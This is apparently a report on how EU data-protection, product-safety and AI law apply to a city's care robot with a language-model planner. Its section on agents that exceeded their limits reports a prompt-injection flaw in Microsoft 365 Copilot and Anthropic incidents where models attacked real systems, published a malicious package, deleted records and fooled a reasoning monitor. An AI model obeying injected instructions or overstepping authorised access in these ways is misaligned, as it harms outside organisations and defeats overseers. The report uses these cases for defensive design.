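| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited weaknesses and serious incidents | Manufacturers |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: ban on systems for sexual images without consent and child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems marketed before August 2026 | Providers; for the ban, also deployers |
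| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, probably including the care robot's ranking | Providers and deployers |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | Mainly manufacturers |
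| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products; deadline for adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Providers and deployers; for the deadline, the Commission |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act: end of the grace period for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers |

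## Building data protection into the design

Article 25 of the GDPR places two duties on the city as the care robot's controller. First, the city must build safeguards into its processing, both while planning it and for as long as it continues. Safeguards can be technical, such as encryption, or organisational, such as staff training. Second, the city must set up the processing so that, by default, it uses only the personal data needed for each purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, explained both duties in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020).

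### How a controller chooses safeguards

Under Article 25, the controller chooses the safeguards after weighing the state of the art, the cost, the circumstances of the processing and the risks to people. The article contains no list of required safeguards.

The state of the art is the most effective technology on the market, which usually lags behind the newest research. It changes over time. If most care robots come to detect falls without transmitting video, a city whose robots still stream video to a server could breach Article 25 even if its system hasn't changed.

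The EDPB lets a controller pick the cheaper of two effective safeguards, but not use expense as a reason to have none. The circumstances matter a great deal for the care robot, because it works in bedrooms, handles health data and serves people who depend on the service that installed it. Risk means harm to those people, such as a burglar learning that a client lives alone, and the controller has to judge how likely and severe each harm is.

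The safeguards must also work, and the controller must be able to show that they do. The EDPB suggests indicators such as error rates, the number of complaints or the time taken to answer people's requests. A controller without such figures can instead explain why it considers a safeguard effective.

The rule on defaults covers how much data a controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The controller should switch off every function in bought-in software that has no legal basis or does not fit the purpose. If the planner's language model comes with a chat history that the robot does not need, it should be off when the client unpacks the robot. Limits on access must still let people who need the data see them in an emergency, so the carer who answers a fall alarm needs to see the alarm at once.

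### A working order for the care robot

The work goes best in a fixed order, because each step reduces what the next one has to protect. The team maps every flow of data and drops what the purpose does not need. It then decides what data can stay on the device, how long to keep the rest and which default settings to ship. The team checks the resulting design with an impact assessment, then takes measurements once the system is in use. The table uses invented figures to show possible results of the first five steps.

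| Data | What the purpose needs | Where it goes | Retention | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A body's outline, to detect a fall | Stay on the robot; a short clip goes to the care service after an unanswered alarm | Seconds; 30 days for alarm clips | Camera off in the bathroom |
| Sound | Cries for help and answers to the robot | The robot turns speech into text and sends the planner only requests | Sound: none; text: 24 hours | Microphone reacts only to the robot's name and to cries for help |
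| Medicine record | Which doses the client took | Robot and the client's nurse | 90 days | No other staff can open it |
| Long-term memory | Habits and wishes that affect care | Stays on the robot | Review every six months | No notes about other people |
| Weekly ranking | Urgency of a visit, with reasons | City's server | One year, for complaints | Only planners of visits can open it |

Mapping means following each kind of data from the sensor to its deletion, including copies in backups, error reports and suppliers' systems. Teams often miss these copies. For example, a clip that an engineer deletes from the server after 30 days may still be in a crash report.

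The team can decide what to drop by asking what would fail without each item. The fall detector has to detect a body on the floor, but it doesn't need to capture a face or an image sharp enough to show the letters on the table, so a depth sensor may work better than a camera.

Processing data on the device keeps it away from the company's staff and from anyone who breaks into the company's servers. It does not exempt the city from the GDPR, because whoever decides the purposes of processing can be a controller without ever seeing the data. A model small enough to run on the robot may also recognise slurred speech less accurately than a large one in a data centre, and clients with slurred speech are the ones who most need the speech recognition to work.

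Retention periods only help if the system deletes data automatically when they expire. The EDPB expects systematic procedures for deleting or anonymising data, and a period that exists only in a policy document does not meet that standard. The ranking needs to be kept longer than the clips because a client may want to challenge it.

The city must carry out the impact assessment before the first robot goes into use, since the system monitors vulnerable people at home and records their health. The assessment describes the processing, justifies it, sets out the risks and matches each with a safeguard. If a high risk remains, the city has to consult the data protection authority before using the robots. Only the company knows how the robot works, so the city should require the company's help in the contract.

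Measuring comes last but is still necessary, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 robots each raise one false fall alarm a week, and clients actually fall 20 times a week in total. If the care service receives a clip of each event, 98% of the 1,020 clips show somebody who has not fallen, perhaps somebody getting dressed. The company then changes the design so that the robot first asks whether the client is all right and waits 20 seconds. If this stops nine in ten false alarms, the service receives 100 needless clips a week instead of 1,000. The team must also count missed falls, because a client who has broken a hip may still say that everything is fine.

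### Visitors, and the Charter's three promises

The first promise in the 2017 Charter was to obtain consent before any interaction, but a neighbour who drops in for coffee has not signed a consent form. The GDPR does not always require consent, which is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The others are a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of somebody's life, a public task and legitimate interests. A public care service will usually rely on the public task that the law gives it. For health data it needs a further ground, such as providing health or social care. If a client is unconscious, the protection of life covers the call for help.

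These other grounds can protect people better than consent does. A client who fears losing visits is not free to refuse, and an elderly person may press "yes" on a screen just to make it go away. Under the public-task ground, the city has to show that it needs the data. If the robot can detect falls without recording the neighbour's conversation, the city has no ground for recording it.

The neighbour still has a right to know that the robot is collecting data about them. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. It held that the cameras' operator collects data directly from the people it films, so it must inform them at that moment. The city could inform the robot's visitors with a notice at the front door, a light on the camera and a short spoken sentence. Where the city relies on its public task as the legal basis, visitors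 can also object, and the city must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A button that pauses everything except the fall detector would give visitors a practical way to object.

The robot can also store information about people who have never been in the flat. If a client mentions that her daughter has cancer, the planner may store that fact about the daughter's health. The default in the table, which is to keep no notes about other people, prevents this, with an exception for the daughter's telephone number as an emergency contact.

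Visitors have less protection from a robot that a family buys for itself, because EU data protection law exempts household activities. But in 2014 the Court of Justice held that this exemption did not cover a Czech homeowner's camera that also filmed the public footpath, so a family whose robot films the street from a window may have to comply with the GDPR.

The Charter's second promise was that nobody would be identifiable except in exceptional circumstances. The GDPR does not require controllers to make people anonymous, but it stops applying once data are anonymous, which gives controllers a strong reason to anonymise them. Pseudonymisation is not enough. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB proposes three tests: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other records about the same person, or infer something about that person from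 the data. Data are safely anonymous if they pass all three tests and need closer study if they fail any.

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute has no realistic way to identify anyone, the records may be anonymous for the institute but still personal for the hospital. The care robot's company cannot use this argument for recordings it stores on the city's behalf. A processor has to judge whether data are anonymous from the controller's position, and the city, as controller, knows which client has which robot.

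The third promise was to delete a person's data from all datasets whenever they ask. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can demand erasure in certain cases, for example when the controller no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when the processing was unlawful. The controller may refuse if it must keep the data by law or needs them for a legal claim. A client who asks the city to delete a month-old alarm clip should normally succeed, but the city may keep the clip if the client's family is suing over a late ambulance.

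### When the planner chooses its own data

In ordinary software, engineers fix the data flows in advance, so a map of them stays correct until the next release. An AI agent divides a goal into steps and chooses sources and services as it works, so a map made in advance can show only which data flows are possible.

Data protection authorities began to address this in 2025. In April that year the EDPB published *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations: Large Language Models*, a report it had commissioned from an outside expert, Isabel Barberá. One of its worked examples is an assistant that manages a user's travel and diary. The British regulator published a short commentary in January 2026, and the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, published a much longer guide on 18 February. In *A February in the lives of European privacy regulators*, Pliauškaitė calls the Spanish guide the first this elaborate from a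 European data protection authority.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the AEPD treats the degree of autonomy as a design decision that the controller must justify and document for each use. An agent can be limited to proposing actions, allowed to act with human approval, or allowed to act while a human only watches. The controller therefore cannot excuse an action by saying that the agent chose it, since somebody decided to give the agent that choice.

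Much of the guide is about limiting what an agent can access. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the list and read every name, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. The same choice arises when the care robot's planner checks on a repeat prescription. An engineer can block the planner's access to the pharmacy's records and give it a tool that returns only "ready" or "not ready".

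Several of the AEPD's other measures fit the robot:

- a list of approved services for each purpose, so that the planner cannot call one that nobody has checked;
- filters between the steps of a task, which remove personal data before they reach an outside service;
- separate memories for separate purposes and clients, so that one client's illness does not surface in a conversation with another;
- a ban on giving consent without some human control, because an agent that wants to read a web page might accept its terms in the client's name;
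- human approval before the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting records or sending messages.

Memory needs the most care because it comes in several forms. The AEPD counts activity logs as a second memory, alongside what the agent stores about a client. If an outside supplier runs the planner's model, the supplier's logs can collect the requests of all 1,000 clients in one place. The AEPD recommends that such a component store almost nothing about the content of requests, while the controller keeps the record it needs. How much to keep is a separate question that belongs under traceability.

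The AEPD also adopts a "rule of 2" from computer security, under which an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive data and unsupervised action. The care robot combines all three: it picks up speech from visitors and the television, has access to the client's medicine record, and can make phone calls on its own. One solution is to have a small, separate emergency program that detects the cry for help and makes the call but cannot access the medicine record. A nurse reads the record out to the ambulance crew.

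Errors also add up over many steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step task comes out right about 67% of the time. An agent that misreads one pharmacy entry may store the mistake in memory and use it to rank the client for weeks, which is bad care and breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle.

The guide is better at identifying dangers than at ranking them. Its 71 pages list dozens of measures that a controller "could" adopt, but give few thresholds for when it must. The guide also leaves out domestic use, so it doesn't help a family that owns a robot. It does answer the city's main question, which is how to minimise data when a designer cannot predict which data an agent will fetch. In that case, the designer has a duty to limit what the agent can fetch.

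### Can a trained model forget a client?

The company may want to train its planner on clients' conversations. If the finished model counts as anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and nobody can demand erasure from it. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that they are not always anonymous.

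Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though the model contains no list of names. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. The team recovered more than 10,000 passages for about 200 dollars.

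The EDPB considers an AI model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting the personal data of people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, against all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a client's voice, can never count as anonymous.

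Regulators judge each model separately. They should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, which attacks it tested the model against, and what it documented. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one the developer publishes. If the documentation does not support a claim of anonymity, the regulator can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even without extracting personal data from the model.

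Among the training methods the EDPB mentions is differential privacy, which has a mathematical definition. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a client's data as without them, so an attacker who studies the model learns little about whether it was trained on that client's data. Developers achieve this by limiting each person's influence on training and adding random noise. If a company has only 1,000 clients, the noise needed to protect each of them may also hide much of what the company hoped to learn.

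If the model is not anonymous, a client may have a right to have their data erased from it, which is hard to do. Each conversation used in training slightly changes a great many parameters, and later training builds on those changes, so the client's data are not stored in any one place. The certain way to remove them is to retrain the model without them, which is slow and expensive for a large model.

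In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed to delete a client's data. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove one client's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 equal parts, this takes roughly a twentieth of the work of retraining on everything. However, models trained on small parts tend to be less accurate, and the developer has to plan for deletion before training starts.

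Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers, but testers cannot easily tell whether the model has lost the information or merely stopped showing it. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models treated with methods that also try to preserve general abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the same models to four-bit form, the figure rose to 83%. Engineers use this kind of compression to fit a model onto a small device like the care robot, so information that seemed to be deleted when the model was tested in the data centre could reappear once the model is running in the client's home.

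The better design keeps clients' data out of the model's parameters. The planner can look up a client's habits in the long-term memory, an ordinary database from which a carer can delete an entry in seconds. This also makes the Charter's third promise achievable for most of the information the robot holds.

### Safeguards that defeat people's rights

Stripping identifiers from data is meant to protect people, but it can also leave them without remedies, as Veale, Binns and Ausloos (2018) showed in *When Data Protection by Design and Data Subject Rights Clash*. In one of their cases, Apple stored recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, under a random identifier instead of the customer's name. When asked for a copy, it replied that it could not tell which recordings belonged to whom. In another, Transport for London ran a trial that followed passengers' phones through Underground stations.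 It replaced the phones' identifiers with codes and also declined requests for access.

In both cases the data were still about individuals. A determined intruder who knew a person's voice, or a few of a passenger's journeys, might have picked out the right records and used them to do harm, even though the organisation could not find them for that person's benefit. The three researchers wanted controllers to admit that such a design trades one protection against another, and to look for ways of providing both. They did not conclude that firms should keep names on everything.

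Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not keep extra information just to identify people, but if someone supplies information that identifies their records, their data rights apply again. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on the right of access apply this to online advertising, where a person can supply the identifier stored in a cookie. The AEPD has since taken a stricter position on agents, saying that their memory must be designed so that people can see, correct and delete their data.

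This works only if people can get the identifier, and Siri's users could not. The care robot's company can easily avoid the problem by storing alarm clips under random codes and keeping the list of codes on the robot itself. A client who wants the clips presses a button, and the robot sends the codes along with the request. The client keeps all their rights without the company ever learning their name.

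### Large fines, few instructions

Lee Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, doubted from the start that Article 25 would change much. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), he argued that the provision's language was vague, that it was not written clearly for the people who engineer systems, and that it gave them only weak incentives to build privacy in.

Experience has confirmed the first two criticisms. In *Unlocking Data Protection by Design and by Default*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, examined more than 92 regulators' cases, court rulings and guidelines from 16 European countries, the United Kingdom and the EDPB. Some authorities apply Article 25 before anything has gone wrong, or even to processing still being planned. Others hesitate to find a breach after an isolated incident. Most avoid naming the safeguards that would have been enough,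 so engineers can learn from the decisions what failed but seldom how to comply.

Bygrave's argument about incentives is weaker now. The Future of Privacy Forum found that breaches of Article 25 had led to some of the highest fines under the GDPR. In November 2022 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million for breaches of Article 25 alone, after strangers used Facebook's search and contact tools to collect the details of about 533 million users.

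On 17 December 2024, the day the EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta another €251 million. The case concerned a flaw in how three Facebook features worked together. One let users view their own profile as another person would see it. When a new video uploader appeared in that view together with a tool for birthday greetings, it produced a digital key to the other person's account. In September 2018 attackers used such keys to enter about 29 million accounts, roughly 3 million of them in Europe. Of the fine, €130 million was for failing to build data protection into the design, €110 million was for failing to protect data by default, and the remaining €11 million was for shortcomings in how Meta reported and documented the breach.

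The decision concerned features that each had a reasonable purpose but caused harm together. Anyone who builds agents faces the same risk, because an agent combines tools in ways that nobody has listed. A review that checks the pharmacy tool and the telephone tool separately can miss what the planner does with both.

Large fines are a weak deterrent in the care robot case, however. The maximum for a breach of Article 25 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a company like Meta, but each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all, so in some countries the city risks only an order to change or stop its processing. The company supplying the robot faces no penalty under Article 25 while it acts only as a processor.

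### What the Data Omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would change two of the foundations of this work, starting with the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. The Court of Justice had moved in that direction in September 2025, in a case about coded comments that an EU banking authority passed to a consultancy. But the Court also held that the authority had to tell people about the consultancy, because the comments were personal data when the authority collected them.

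In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB accepts the Court's approach, but it still opposes writing a new definition into the law. At a meeting with the responsible commissioner in June 2026, it warned that the change could significantly weaken people's protection, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*. The Siri case supports this warning, because a firm that can place itself outside the GDPR by discarding identifiers no longer has to offer people any way to access their data.

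The second change would have the GDPR state that developers can rely on their legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, without asking for consent. The Commission also proposed a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to remove them. The EDPB's 2024 opinion already allows developers to rely on legitimate interests if they need the data and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh their own. The effect of the new wording would depend on how seriously courts and regulators take that balancing once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest.

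The member states' October position drops the new definition and would instead have the EDPB help settle how organisations should pseudonymise and anonymise data. It keeps legitimate interests as a legal ground for training, even on data that has not been pseudonymised, and it keeps people's right to object. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl considers that ground shaky.

Business has welcomed the Commission's plans, which supporters say would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The privacy group noyb condemned the member states' version as "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026). Its founder, Max Schrems, had warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). In November, *Digitaler Omnibus*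 (Turki, 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. This would affect the care workers whose voices the robot records.

Schrems's phrase overstates the effect on the care robot. Records of pills and falls are health data, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing them. Clients would also keep the right to object. The risk is greater for ordinary conversations between client and robot, because the company could more easily cite legitimate interests to use them for training, although these conversations often turn to health.

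Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them. Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations with the member states can start. A designer should therefore work to the current definition of personal data, and can do so with some confidence because the member states and the EDPB both want to keep it.

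Data protection by design and by default has been legally binding on controllers since 25 May 2018. The city is the controller for the care service, and the company is the controller for any data it uses for its own purposes, such as training its planner. The EDPB's guidelines and the AEPD's guide on agents create no new duties, but regulators use them to judge whether a controller has complied. The Charter's stricter provisions on consent, anonymity and deletion are binding only if a contract includes them.

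## Keeping the system safe and its data confidential

The 2017 Charter bars engineers from deploying a robot without safeguarding "the safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation. The European Parliament called reversibility necessary for control because it lets a user undo a robot's last few actions and return to the point before a mistake. Parliament also wanted engineers to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. These demands, unlike the Charter's clauses on consent and anonymity, have close counterparts in product law, which binds the company that makes the care robot even if it never sees a client's data.

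### Privacy duties for manufacturers

The privacy rule for connected radio equipment requires safeguards for the device's user and subscriber. It has been in the Radio Equipment Directive since 2014 but applied to no products until the Commission activated it through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022). The Commission was worried about devices with microphones and other sensors that can record videos or people's sleeping habits, and that strangers may be able to access with a default password. The safeguards must cover the whole device, including the care robot's camera and software as well as its Wi-Fi chip.

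This rule protects only the user and the subscriber, so it does not cover a visiting neighbour. It also does not apply if the robot counts as a medical device. Medical device law has its own security requirements, but the Commission described them as addressing only "certain elements" of the same risks.

The Cyber Resilience Act will replace the radio rule on 11 December 2027. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the rule from that day because the Act's requirements include everything in it. Annex I to the Act (European Union, 2024) lists the requirements for products with digital elements, which depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment. Several apply to all data, "personal or other", so they protect the neighbour's voice as well as the client's. The table compares them with a controller's duties under the GDPR.

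| Controller's duty under the GDPR | Manufacturer's duty under the Cyber Resilience Act | What the manufacturer's duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Process only the data needed for a lawful purpose | Make a product that processes only the data needed for its intended purpose | Whether the purpose is lawful |
| Set defaults that limit collection, storage and access | Ship the product with secure default settings and a way to reset it | How long the product keeps data |
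| Keep data confidential | Control access, and protect data by means such as encryption | Very little |
| Erase data when the law requires it | Let users remove all their data permanently and easily | Requests from people who are not users |
| Tell people about the processing and answer their requests | None | The whole duty |

Together, the two rules come close to the duty for producers that Albrecht proposed for the GDPR in 2013. They apply to the company before it sells any robots, whether the buyer is a city or a family.

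The weak point is the intended purpose, because the company chooses it. If the company advertises the robot as a companion that gets to know the whole family, it can justify far more recording than if it advertises the robot as a fall detector. Under the GDPR, a controller would first have to show that getting to know the whole family is a legitimate purpose for a care service.

After the sale, the company must still keep a list of the robot's software components, fix weaknesses without delay and provide security updates, normally free of charge. It must deliver those updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. The separation matters for a robot with a language-model planner because a city should be able to fix a security flaw without also receiving a new planner that behaves differently.

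### Stopping a robot that moves

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), exempts some household appliances intended for domestic use. The exemption probably covers a robot vacuum cleaner, but not a care robot sold to a professional service.

Under the Regulation, neither a foreseeable attack nor a lost network connection may lead to a dangerous situation. If the planner runs in a data centre, the robot needs enough onboard control to stop safely when the Wi-Fi fails. The manufacturer must also prevent the robot from changing its own settings in dangerous ways while it learns. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command.

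Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see, reach quickly and use in every operating mode. It must end the danger as fast as possible without creating additional risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. This helps decide whether the stop should also turn off the fall alarm, which the Charter left unclear for its kill switch. Cutting power to the whole robot would endanger a client lying on the floor, so the button should stop the wheels and the arm but leave the alarm running. A second control should pause the cameras and outgoing messages. A client may also choose to turn the alarm off, provided the care service is told and can telephone instead.

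Emergency stops must be a backup to other safeguards "and not a substitute for them", so the company cannot defend a robot arm that grips too hard by saying that it has a stop button.

Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards until machinery law has its own standards for AI. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle need one assessment instead of two for a machine and its AI safety component after the AI Omnibus. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on the detailed requirements the Commission writes.

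### Risks and incidents under the AI Act

For a high-risk system such as the weekly ranking, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, remove them by design where it can, control the rest, and test the system against metrics set in advance. These include risks from foreseeable misuse, so the company should expect, for instance, that a busy care service will start using the ranking to decide who needs no visit.

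Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the Commission's summary in *Article 15*, providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and take measures against attacks such as tampering with training data or giving the system misleading inputs. An attack on the care robot could be as simple as a son falsely telling it that his mother missed some pills, because he has discovered that missed pills move her up the list.

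The Charter's demand for prompt disclosure has become two reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting, including those in robots sold years ago. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, both through a single online platform. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes this platform. These duties are narrower than the Charter's demand, because a company need not report a weakness that nobody has exploited, although from December 2027 it will have to fix it.

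Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect on the care robot until then. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the company a form it can use to practise reporting.

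### Agents that exceeded their limits

Security rules mostly address intruders and faulty components, but an AI agent can do similar damage with access its designers gave it.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer questions. An outsider could email an employee a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could follow those instructions and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Copilot needed access to both the email and the internal documents to do its job, but it had no reliable way to keep text in an email from being treated as instructions.

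In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, examined four cases that harmed real organisations. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a machine and find hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. Nobody had specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

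In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic later re-ran the model from various points with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous, so a safeguard is weak if it depends on the agent correctly judging its own situation.

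Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company during an exercise even though it had identified the company as real. The company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise, and the model treated this as permission to attack. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating what an agent may do therefore helps, but is not enough by itself. The care robot could make a similar mistake with two contacts who are both called Anna.

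An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. It continued in most re-runs, so it stopped the first time partly by luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely, but it suggests that an agent needs a way to give up and hand the task to a person.

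The conditions were unusual because the models were told to break into something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. That may be true, but most useful agents need some connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The care robot also needs a connection to call for help, so its designers must limit what it can do with it.

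### Sending a health note to a relative

Suppose a client's daughter messages the robot to ask how her mother is after a fall. The client has agreed that her daughter may hear about falls and nurses' visits, but wants to keep her medicines private. The company can design for this request in seven steps.

1. **List what the system can reach.** The planner can reach the contact list, the fall record, the medicine record and a messaging account, which also contains old messages. Engineers should test these connections, because the Anthropic models could reach an internet that their instructions said was unavailable.
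2. **Grant the least access that works.** For this task, the planner gets a tool that returns the date of the last fall and the result of the nurse's visit. It cannot open the medicine record.
3. **Separate trusted instructions from outside content.** The daughter's message is a request, and it cannot change the robot's rules. A language model receives rules and messages as one stream of text, so telling it to ignore commands in messages is unreliable. Ordinary software outside the model should decide which tools remain available once the message has arrived.
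4. **Sort actions into reversible and irreversible.** The planner can rewrite a draft as often as it likes. Once the daughter has read the note, nobody can take the information back.
5. **Require approval for irreversible actions.** The robot reads the note aloud, names the recipient and asks the client. Her approval covers only that text and that recipient, so the sending software checks that neither has changed.
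6. **Test the stop function.** Testers press stop while the planner is drafting, while it is waiting for approval and just after the client has agreed. They check that a message waiting on the company's server stops too. They also interrupt longer tasks, since a planner that has cancelled one prescription but not yet ordered the next could leave the client without medicine.
7. **Prepare incident reports.** If the note goes to the wrong Anna, the company has to tell the city without undue delay. The city then normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also check whether it has to make a report of its own under the Cyber Resilience Act or, later, the AI Act. Both should decide in advance who does this at a weekend.

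Whether an action can be undone is a good starting point for deciding when to ask, but waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The table shows how the designer might weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | Yes, at once | None |
| Order a repeat prescription | Yes, until the pharmacy sends it | Tell the nurse, who can cancel |
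| Delete an entry from the robot's memory | Only if a copy remains | Keep a copy for seven days, unless the client wants it gone at once |
| Send a health note | No | Ask the client first |
| Call an ambulance for a client who does not answer | No, but delay may be fatal | Agree on the rule in advance and let the robot call |

### When people cannot keep up

A stop button is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time to press it. An agent that sends a message in under a second has finished before a carer can reach the button. Few people can watch an agent throughout a 34-hour run, so they may miss the problem.

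Approval steps can fail if they are too frequent. Suppose each of the 1,000 care robots asks the care service for approval 12 times a day, and a carer needs 30 seconds to check each request properly. Checking them all would take 100 hours of work a day. The staff will soon start approving requests without reading them, so the company will still have a record of each approval, but the clients will be less protected.

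The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to avoid overloading operators with information, letting the machine set the pace of work, and requiring monitoring that needs long concentration. These rules concern people who operate machines, but a carer with a screen full of requests has the same limits.

One remedy is for the robot to ask less often. The client can approve once a weekly note to her daughter that covers only falls and visits, and the robot asks again only before including anything else. If such permissions reduce the total to 200 requests a day, checking them takes 100 minutes instead of 100 hours. But the permissions must stay narrow, or they become the blanket consent that Nevejans warned against.

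Designers can also slow the agent down where speed has little value. A robot that holds each note for ten minutes before sending it gives the client time to cancel it, but this does not work for emergencies. Fixed limits work at any speed because they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. For example, the messaging software can refuse recipients who are not on the client's list, or stop after five messages in an hour.

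A second program could also check each action and block dangerous ones before they happen. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the checks in its coding tool would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. A monitor for the care robot should therefore look at what the planner is about to send and to whom, and give little weight to the planner's explanation. Anthropic already knew about the incidents it used for testing, so the monitors may do worse on new ones.

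Better models will help, but the other safeguards will still be necessary. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. The objection to stop buttons and approvals applies to systems that rely on them as the main protection, but when a system already limits what the agent can reach, people have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

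The GDPR has required controllers and processors to keep personal data secure since 25 May 2018, so this general duty covers both the city and the company. Manufacturers have had to protect users' data in connected radio equipment since 1 August 2025, and the Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The Machinery Regulation will apply to them from 20 January 2027, and the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December 2027. Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act will apply to the provider of the care robot's ranking from 2 December 2027, when Article 73 should also take practical effect. None of these laws specifically requires a robot to ask before it sends a health note, but the city and the company would find it hard to justify leaving out that step.

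## Keeping decisions traceable as autonomy grows

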